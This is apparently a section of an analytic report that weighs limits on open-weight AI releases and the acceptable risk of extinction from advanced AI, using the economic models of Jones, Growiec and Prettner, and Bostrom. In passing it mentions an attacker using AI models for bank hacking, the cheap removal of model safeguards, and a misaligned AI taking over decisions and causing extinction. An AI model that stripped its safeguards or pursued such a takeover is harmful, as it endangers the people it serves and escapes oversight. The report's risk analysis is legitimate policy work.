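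The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that the attacker relied mainly on an open DeepSeek model. But the attacker also used the American model Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked Claude where people trade stolen Korean data. Without open models, the attacker might have used closed ones for more of the work, which weakens the case as evidence for a ban. The banks responded as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise, by using AI to test and defend their own systems.

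The best evidence for restricting release comes from a temporary restriction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a powerful hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, released five months later, had similar abilities. In this case, limiting access made society more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such limits may help in the short run. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about restrictions meant to last.

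### A break-even formula for two worlds

Suppose the world is either dangerous or safe. In the dangerous world AI will kill everyone within a decade unless someone prevents it, so the probability of being in that world, *p*, is also the catastrophe probability. A restriction on open weights prevents an expected harm *a* in the dangerous world. In the safe world it causes a harm *b*, through weaker competition, lost research and worse defences. The restriction pays when

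*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

which rearranges to

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If restricting release prevents as much harm in the dangerous world as it causes in the safe one, it is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. If it prevents 999 times as much harm as it causes, it is justified at any risk above 0.1%. For ratios between these two, the threshold lies between 0.1% and 50%, so the restriction is justified at a 50% risk but not at 0.1%.

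For illustration, let *b* be $100 billion, which is 1% of a decade's benefits if AI is worth $1 trillion a year to Americans. Let *a* be some share of the $3,400 trillion value of all American lives used in earlier sections.

| Share of the danger removed | *a* | Break-even probability | Net result at 0.1% | Net result at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $340 trillion | 0.03% | Gain of $240 billion | Gain of $170 trillion |
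| 1% | $34 trillion | 0.3% | Loss of $66 billion | Gain of $17 trillion |
| 0.01% | $340 billion | 23% | Loss of $100 billion | Gain of $120 billion |
| 0.001% | $34 billion | 75% | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $33 billion |

With these figures, whether to restrict releases depends on the probability of catastrophe if the restriction would remove between about 0.003% and 3% of the danger. A government has reason to restrict open releases if the probability is above the break-even point, and to encourage them, as the bill in Congress would, if it is below.

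The formula assumes that both harms are positive, but each side in the debate has an argument that one of them isn't. If open models enable more crime than they prevent, a restriction helps even in the safe world, so it is justified at any probability of catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor's bolder claim is right, a restriction does harm even in the dangerous world and is never justified. People who disagree about these questions can want opposite policies even if they agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe.

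Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation. They distrust the probabilities, and they also argue that nobody can measure what people lose when a government restricts AI and that it is unclear how much weight to give an illegitimate limit on freedom. The formula can't resolve these objections, but it does show what someone has to believe to support a restriction at a given probability.

It also leaves out the fact that a government can allow a release later but can't undo one. Suppose a government expects to learn within a year which world it is in, and a year's wait costs $10 billion in the safe world. If a restriction removes 0.01% of the danger, waiting a year breaks even at about 3%, and a ten-year restriction at 23%. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments may keep and extend powers they take in an emergency. Waiting also achieves little if someone else publishes an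 equally capable model in the meantime.

### What one country can prevent

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. New models follow quickly. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, about six months behind the closed model it most resembled. Within weeks, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CAISI found better at hacking.

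A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees shows how far these models have spread in the United States. The chairs worry about security and dependence on China and barely discuss extinction, but their findings bear on how much any restriction could achieve. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and expects that replacing one would take six months.

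Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a government could not find this use by tracing payments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee adds that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

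If the United States stopped only its own developers from publishing weights, anyone who wanted an open model could use a Chinese one. The ban would matter mainly when an American developer would otherwise have published a better model. Based on AISI's figures, it might delay public access to a given level of hacking ability by four to seven months. If the danger from open models were spread evenly over ten years, a six-month delay would remove a twentieth of it. This estimate may be too high for a single, final catastrophe, which a delay only postpones unless people use the time to prepare.

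Let *k* be the share of the prevented harm that remains after people switch to foreign models. The restriction then pays only when

*p* > *b* / (*k* × *a* + *b*)

If there were no substitutes, a restriction that removes 1% of the danger would break even at a 0.3% probability of catastrophe. The break-even probability rises to 5.6% if *k* is 1/20, 23% if it is 1/100, and 75% if it is 1/1,000. In the last case, even someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% should oppose the restriction.

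Foreign models would still be available as substitutes even if the risk of catastrophe were high. At a 50% risk, the restriction would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if there were no substitutes, but by only 0.025 points if substitutes reduced its effect to a twentieth (*k* = 1/20). At a 0.1% risk and the same *k*, the reduction would be 0.00005 points.

Substitutes can also reduce the cost. If American companies switch to Chinese models that serve them just as well, they lose little, and *b* falls along with *a*. If both fall in the same proportion, the break-even probability doesn't change, but the policy does little good or harm. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would prevent this switch. Law-abiding companies would then bear the full cost, while an attacker like the one in South Korea, whose main server was in Hong Kong, could still use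 Chinese models.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to start an American open-weight programme. They do not propose a general ban. These measures might well reduce dependence on China, but if publishing any capable weights is dangerous, a successful American programme would add to the danger.

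American policy may have more influence over Chinese models than these calculations assume. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. If much of China's progress depends on this, closed American labs could slow the spread of dangerous abilities by protecting their models better, without restrictions on open releases. The effect would be hard to predict because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how well they would do without American outputs.

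China could also release fewer open-weight models. The committee's report says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, or if the two governments reached an agreement, *k* would move towards 1, and the break-even probability in the example would fall from 5.6% back towards 0.3%. Weights that are already public would remain available, so a later agreement could cover only newer and more capable models.

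## Whether to build a powerful but risky AI at all

Safety research and limits on release can reduce the danger from AI but not eliminate it. If the remaining risk is large, a society has to decide whether to build the AI anyway, which depends on how much risk its benefits are worth. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He put his own at up to 2%. The answers he hoped for included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

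The 2% was a limit on acceptable risk, as Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* after some readers took it for a forecast. His actual forecast happened to be about the same. He saw a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Because his forecast is about equal to his limit, a small change in either could reverse his advice. One reader thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below about 30%, a level at which Aaronson's limit would require a halt.

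A Faust parameter is the probability of catastrophe at which building the AI breaks even. Aaronson chose his by introspection, while *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) derives one from standard economics, using two models that weigh extra consumption against the chance that AI kills everyone. In both models, a social planner decides, meaning an imagined person who wants what is best for the whole population.

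### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simple model, the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, and each year also brings a fixed chance of extinction. The planner chooses how many years to run it. All the growth and all the risk then arrive at once, and if people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

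*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from the extra danger, and the right side is the gain from the extra growth. The discount rate and the size of the population cancel out, because everyone shares both the gain and the loss.

Jones sets *v* at 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The AI is therefore worth starting only if the yearly risk is below a sixth of 10%, or 1.7%. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so at some point the planner switches the AI off.

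When that point comes depends on the risk aversion coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, which economists call log utility, *v* rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1. If the yearly risk is 1%, the planner runs the AI until *v* reaches 10. For that, the logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit on *v* is 5. *v* for Americans is already above that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

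| Risk aversion | Best running time at a yearly risk of 1% | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk | Best running time at a yearly risk of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | None |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. Still, the drop from 40 years to none shows that two people with a risk aversion of 1 and nearly the same risk estimate could easily want opposite policies.

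In this model, lowering the AI's yearly risk does not always lower the total risk, because the planner may run the AI for longer. At a yearly risk of 0.1% and a risk aversion of 1, the planner would run the AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61% (calculated for this report). At the same yearly risk but a risk aversion of 2, the planner would stop after 27 years, with a total risk of 2.6%. At that level of risk aversion, the total risk under the best plan never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

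### The highest acceptable risk in a single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the choice people usually have in mind. The planner either deploys the AI for good or never does. Deploying it carries a single, immediate chance of extinction, and if everyone survives that, the danger is over. Let *U*₀ be the total welfare that people can expect without AI, and *U*₁ the welfare they can expect with it if they survive. The planner should deploy the AI if (1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, where *δ* is now the one-off risk. The cutoff, or highest acceptable risk, is therefore

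*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, a limiting case Jones calls a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or falls by half. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. If there are no births, the same calculations apply to a planner who counts only people now alive and discounts their futures at 1%, so the cutoffs below also hold on a person-affecting view.

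| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite growth, mortality halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should build the AI in all of these cases, while someone who puts it at 50% should build it in only three. Those three combine a risk aversion close to 1 with infinite growth, longer lives or both. Between those estimates, people who agree on the risk can still disagree about whether to build it. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth.

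The cutoff for infinite growth and a risk aversion of 2 can be worked out by hand. At that risk aversion, utility, which measures how good a year of someone's life is, has a ceiling. If the ceiling is 7, an average American's life today scores 6, so even infinite wealth can add only 1/7 of the ceiling. Without AI, ordinary growth would shrink that gap by 2% a year. The planner also discounts each later year by 2%, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. Because the two rates are equal, ordinary growth closes half the gap over the whole discounted future, so AI can close only the other half. The cutoff is therefore 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

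Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, where infinite growth raises the cutoff by at most a couple of percentage points. But near 1, infinite growth raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%, so the claim is quite wrong. At 1 or below, infinite consumption has infinite value, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study such choices use a coefficient above 1.

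However, the economist Philip Trammell objects that new products may raise the ceiling as well as move people towards it, since a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics. Houlden (2024) reports this objection in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that explains and extends Jones's paper. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling by a tenth, the 7.1% cutoff would become 15.6% (calculated for this report). Nobody has a good way to measure how far the ceiling might move.

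Jones also points out that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. At a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff for infinite growth is inversely proportional to a person's consumption. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 14% risk of extinction, and someone who consumes twice the average only 3.6%. A single cutoff for the whole population doesn't show these differences. It also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, and a poor person who expected no share would have no reason to accept more risk than a rich one.

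### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

At a risk aversion of 2, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, while making people infinitely rich raises it only to 7.1%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does for someone who already has plenty.

Without AI, the planner effectively discounts each person's future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. At that rate, an endless future is worth 50 years of life today. If AI halves mortality, the rate falls to 1.5% and the same future is worth 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so the planner could accept a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives alone. Houlden gives the same explanation for why Jones's cutoffs settle near 25% when risk aversion is high.

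The next table, calculated for this report with Jones's equations, separates the two benefits.

| Risk aversion | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for halved mortality alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% |

How fast extra wealth loses its value greatly affects the first column but barely affects the second. AI can also have a large effect even if it cuts mortality by much less than half. At a risk aversion of 2, adding a one-twentieth cut in mortality to 10% growth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.3%, slightly more than infinite wealth would raise it.

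This is the best economic argument for accepting a substantial risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar argument, defending faster progress mainly because medical advances, prosperity and new products would benefit the billions of people alive today.

The argument depends on when the medicine arrives and whether people could get it some other way. If AI took 20 years to halve mortality, the 29% cutoff would fall to about 23%. If AI halved it at once, but people could have the same medicine 20 years later without the dangerous system, the cutoff would fall to about 12% (both calculated for this report). Jones's planner has no such alternative, because rejecting the AI means keeping today's mortality forever. Jones notes that delaying until the AI is safer may be best, and that his calculations apply once nobody can lower the risk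 further.

The cutoff also depends on his assumption that everyone can expect another 100 years, because older and sicker people have more to gain from the gamble and less to lose. He bases the value of a year of life on a typical 40-year-old with 40 years left. If everyone instead had 40 more years on average, and AI doubled that to 80, the cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth would rise from 29% to 40% (calculated for this report).

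For longtermists, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI only makes people rich or also reduces mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the planner gives far more weight to the future, while keeping risk aversion at 2 and growth infinite. If AI only makes people rich, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%.

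The 91% depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. Fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever, and the planner values all the additional people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. Even that result assumes that giving future people longer lives can justify risking that they never exist.

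### Much lower cutoffs from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and, in the April 2026 version of their paper, reach cutoffs that can be thousands of times lower. They consider "transformative" AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people. In their model, economic growth explodes only if such an AI takes over the most important decisions, because slow human judgment would otherwise hold growth back. If no AI takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger of extinction. After a takeover, consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year, provided people survive.

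People may die out in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, meaning that its goals conflict with human welfare, and kill everyone at once. Or it may begin with good goals but be unable to correct them as circumstances change, and cause extinction later. The overall probability of doom is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

where *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI later fails. If all four are 50%, the result is 19%.

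Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest *p*₃ the planner should accept if there is no later danger. At a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, this limit is about 45% for a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% for 1.5 and 0.001% for 2. (One sentence in the paper misprints the middle figure as 0.0028%.) They consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. At that level, someone should build the AI if they put the risk at 0.1%, but not if they put it at 1%. At 2, they should not build it for any risk estimate from 0.1% to 50%.

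Those limits apply to the risk after a takeover, which may be far higher than a person's overall estimate. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% with invented numbers that the superforecasters did not give. They assume a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it takes over, and a 10% chance of each kind of failure. With these numbers, the chance of doom after a takeover is 19%, about fifty times the overall estimate. A person could think a catastrophe very unlikely because they expect nobody to build such an AI soon, and still have good reason to oppose building it, since that decision depends on the probability of catastrophe if people do build it.

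The planner would tolerate somewhat more risk if the disaster came later. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and the same discounting and growth, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the chance of immediate extinction were 0.003%, the planner would accept a further 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years later. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

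### Where the two papers part

| | Jones's second model | Growiec and Prettner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth without the AI | 2% a year | 1.75% a year |
| Growth with the AI | 10% a year or infinite | 5% to 40% a year |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 | About 11, 430 and 47,000 at risk aversion 1, 1.5 and 2 |
| Effect of AI on mortality | None, or halves it | None |
| When extinction comes | At once | At once, later, or at a rising rate |

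The different values placed on a year of life explain most of the gap. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and life at that minimum has zero utility. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, as though an average American could survive on a dollar a year. (The 47,000 and the values in the table were calculated for this report from their results.) At a risk aversion of 2, people that far above the minimum gain almost nothing from more wealth, so a year of life is worth about $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000.

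The next table, also calculated for this report, keeps their 3% discount rate and 30% growth but changes one other assumption at a time. In the last column, 1 percentage point of the discount rate represents each person's yearly chance of dying, which AI halves.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | If AI halves mortality instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
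| 1 | 45% | 59% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 17% |

With Jones's value of life, the two papers nearly agree. The tiny cutoffs follow from a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports, so they are weak evidence that a cautious society should refuse a 0.1% risk.

Growiec and Prettner treat mortality as a matter of humanity's survival. They accept that AI could protect people from other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and that this would favour building it, but they argue that those dangers are far too small to matter much. Without AI, humanity might last hundreds of thousands of years, and they think an AI without guarantees of safety could cut that to decades.

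Jones's halved mortality means fewer individual deaths from causes such as cancer and heart disease, which are much more likely to kill a person now alive than an asteroid strike is. Growiec and Prettner's reply works for someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species, but it does not answer someone who counts the interests of people now alive. For that person, the last column of the table is a better guide than the first.

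Their comparison also leaves out the option of powerful AI that stays under human control. They accept that such AI would make the economy grow faster than 1.75% a year, though not explosively, and in their account it would bring no extinction risk. But their cutoffs assume 1.75% growth in every future without a takeover. If controlled AI allowed 5% growth, people would have less reason to gamble on AI they don't control, and the 0.28% cutoff would fall to about 0.17% (calculated for this report).

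### What the planner would pay to remove the risk

If nobody can stop AI development, the planner may still be able to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of annual consumption that people would permanently give up to make a risky AI perfectly safe. They use a risk aversion of 1, because at higher levels the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

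At 30% growth, people who give up 87.5% of their consumption every year are always about seven years behind where they would have been. Giving up that much sounds absurd, but it is much easier to believe that people would wait seven years to avoid a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. The answer depends heavily on the assumed boom, which makes the sacrifice lighter and the future more valuable.

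Growiec and Prettner claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to remove the risk, even on Yann LeCun's estimate that it is below 0.01%. Their calculation assumes that an AI takeover would carry a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, removing these two dangers is worth 25% of consumption. But they arrive at LeCun's 0.01% only by also assuming that the chance of a takeover is one in 200. Once that is included, the planner would pay about 0.14% of consumption a year (calculated for this report).

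The following figures, also calculated for this report, use the same assumptions for a single immediate risk.

| Chance of immediate extinction | Share of yearly consumption the planner would pay to remove it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 87.5% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |

Even 0.14% of American consumption is about $27 billion a year, roughly 15 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety worldwide in 2026. So Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world underinvests in safety could still hold after the correction. But these shares of consumption are the most the planner would pay to remove the whole risk. They don't show how much safety the money can buy, and the answer in Jones's 2025 model of safety spending depends largely on that.

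### Growth without AI, and pauses for safety work

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the AI stops, which exaggerates the case for running it. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years it runs. With 10% growth under AI, a yearly risk of 1% and a risk aversion just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, it falls to zero.

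Allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year without the AI lowers the highest yearly risk at which the AI is worth starting from Jones's 1.7% to about 1.2% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.8% at 2 and 0.6% at 3 (calculated for this report, with a 4% discount rate). Ordinary growth matters much less if AI brings growth of 30% a year, because 2% is small by comparison.

Houlden also asks whether the planner should pause before switching the AI on, if safety researchers can use the time to make it less dangerous. He assumes that AI brings growth of 30% a year and a yearly risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. At low risk aversion, the pause can raise the value of the future, by up to 3.3% in his best case. In most other cases he finds a loss of roughly 0.4%, because people have to wait for the growth.

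Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If each year of work lowers the danger by about 10%, a five-year pause brings the yearly risk down from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause brings it down to 0.27%. In the original post, from April 2024, such pauses were worthwhile only at low risk aversion. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his program had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best answer overall. After the correction, pauses are also worthwhile at a risk aversion of 2 and 3.

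The correction makes sense because people who gain little from extra wealth also lose little by waiting for it. With a risk aversion of 2 and a 4% discount rate, the best pause is about five years (calculated for this report). On the same assumptions, even the six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95% brings a small gain, about 0.05% of the value of the future, so the small losses Houlden finds may not be reliable either. He warns against taking any of these numbers literally and adds that a pause achieves nothing unless people use it for safety research.

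### Whether extinction is worse than everyone's separate risk

Both of Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively see extinction as worse, and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

If the planner thinks extinction is twice as bad as the sum of everyone's separate deaths, every cutoff halves. With a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.4%, or from 29% to 14.5% if mortality also halves. If extinction is ten times as bad, these cutoffs fall to 0.5% and 2.9% (calculated for this report). Even then, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should build the AI.

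Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may have evolved a stronger aversion to shared dangers than to private ones, because a family or a species can recover from some deaths by having children, but not from the death of all its members. If so, the risks people take on the roads or at work are a poor guide to the risks they would want humanity to take.

They see a related problem with the risk aversion coefficient. Both papers use a single number for how people spread their consumption over a lifetime and how willing they are to gamble with extinction, and nobody knows whether the two are linked. Economists estimate the coefficient from ordinary decisions about work, saving and money, so applying it to a choice that risks human extinction is a guess. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth from about 35% to 4.9%.

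Growiec and Prettner expect that, in practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make this choice, rather than a planner. These leaders' careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk, and they may feel that their rivals leave them no alternative. A leader with a risk aversion of 1 could sincerely believe that AI's benefits justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, and take that chance on behalf of billions of people who would refuse a one-in-twenty chance.

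## Choosing when to launch superintelligence

People who decide against launching a dangerous AI today can still launch it later, once it is safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long they should wait. His earlier work helped found longtermism, but here he takes the person-affecting view and counts only people now alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

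Bostrom thinks AI development is less like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. A patient with severe heart disease might reasonably accept a dangerous operation. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, but would risk dying first.

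### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, its medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below 97%. If the medicine adds only 20 years, so that survivors live another 60, the cutoff falls to 33%.

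Here *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if someone launches it today. Like the risk after a takeover in Growiec and Prettner's model, it may be much higher than a person's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom's calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, on assumptions that leave out a great deal. When a reader treated 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that the calculation was not meant to show that. The paper adds that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. Still, someone who opposes a launch at a 50% risk needs a reason other than average length of life, unless they expect much smaller medical advances from superintelligence than Bostrom assumes. Jones's cutoffs for acceptable risk also rose far more when AI halved mortality than when it made people infinitely rich.

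### How long to wait

In the timing model, people can launch superintelligence at any time, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Everyone also has a 2.5% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes. The next table shows Bostrom's results for a risk that falls by 10% a year. His tables start at an initial risk of 1%, so the row for 0.1% comes from his formula.

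| Risk if launched today | Best plan without discounting | Best plan at a 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |

A government that controlled the date should therefore launch immediately if it puts the risk at 0.1%, and wait about a decade if it puts the risk at 50%. At a 50% risk, waiting 9.4 years rather than launching immediately raises life expectancy from 700 to 910 years, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. At a 0.1% risk, the same wait lowers life expectancy by about 280 years (all figures calculated for this report).

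Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra life lies centuries ahead, while a failed launch kills people now. However, if life after a successful launch is much better than life today, someone who discounts the future wants it sooner. If life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, it is best to launch at once when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the best wait at a 50% risk falls to 6.7 years.

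### The risk below which immediate launch is best

Let *m* be the yearly chance of death today, *d* the discount rate, *k* the rate at which the risk of a launch falls, and *W* the discounted life expectancy after a successful launch. Someone who launches now can expect (1 − *p*) × *W* discounted years of life.

Waiting brings a gain of *k* × *p* × *W* a year from the falling risk, plus one year of ordinary life for each year of waiting. It costs (*m* + *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *W* a year, because some people die before the launch and the survivors get the benefits later. Launching at once is best when the cost is at least as large as the gain:

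(*m* + *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *W* ≥ *k* × *p* × *W* + 1

Dividing by *W* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* ≤ (*m* + *d* − 1/*W*) / (*m* + *d* + *k*)

Without discounting, *m* is 0.025 and *W* is 1,400. The threshold is then about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year (*k* = 0.105) and 3.4% if it falls by 50% a year (*k* = 0.693).

Bostrom's Appendix A states the same result as a formula for the waiting time, which reaches zero at exactly these thresholds. The formula also reproduces all but one of the entries in his table without discounting. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but it should be 31.4. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the same error.

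The risk threshold for launching doesn't depend on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who starts at 20% and someone who starts at 50% should both launch when it reaches 19%. They disagree only about how long that will take. Someone who starts at 0.1% is so far below the threshold that waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk halved about every ten days (calculated for this report).

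### Why very slow and very fast progress shorten the wait

The next table shows how the best waiting time changes with the pace of safety research when the risk starts at 50%. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the thresholds were calculated for this report with the formula above.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold, no discounting | Best wait from 50% | Launch threshold, 3% discount rate | Best wait from 50% |
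| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | Launch at once | 44% | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | Launch at once | 43% | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | Launch at once | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months | 0.5% | 12 months |

Without discounting, slow safety progress favours an immediate launch, because waiting would lose more lives to ordinary causes than it would be expected to save by making the launch safer. If safety improves very quickly, it is worth waiting until the risk is much lower, but that doesn't take long. The best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate pace.

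At a 3% discount rate, slow progress no longer shortens the wait when the risk starts at 50%. Discounting reduces the 1,400 years to about 33 and the ordinary 40 years to about 18, so launching immediately is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%. Someone who starts at 50% has to wait at least until the risk falls below that level, however long it takes. The choice of discount rate can change the advice at 50% from launching at once to never launching, but at 0.1% it doesn't change any row.

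### Pausing after the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to advance quickly once AGI exists, then soon slow down. He expects the burst because researchers will be able to study AGI directly and use it to help with the research. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. He also assumes a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after success, and a mild reluctance to gamble with years of life. Under these assumptions, the best pause once AGI is ready is zero if the risk today is 1%, about nine months if it is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

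If people could also speed up the work, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and then to pause for 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a 1% risk, the launch would come five years earlier than it otherwise would. It would come 3.7 years earlier at 50% and 2.2 years later at 80%.

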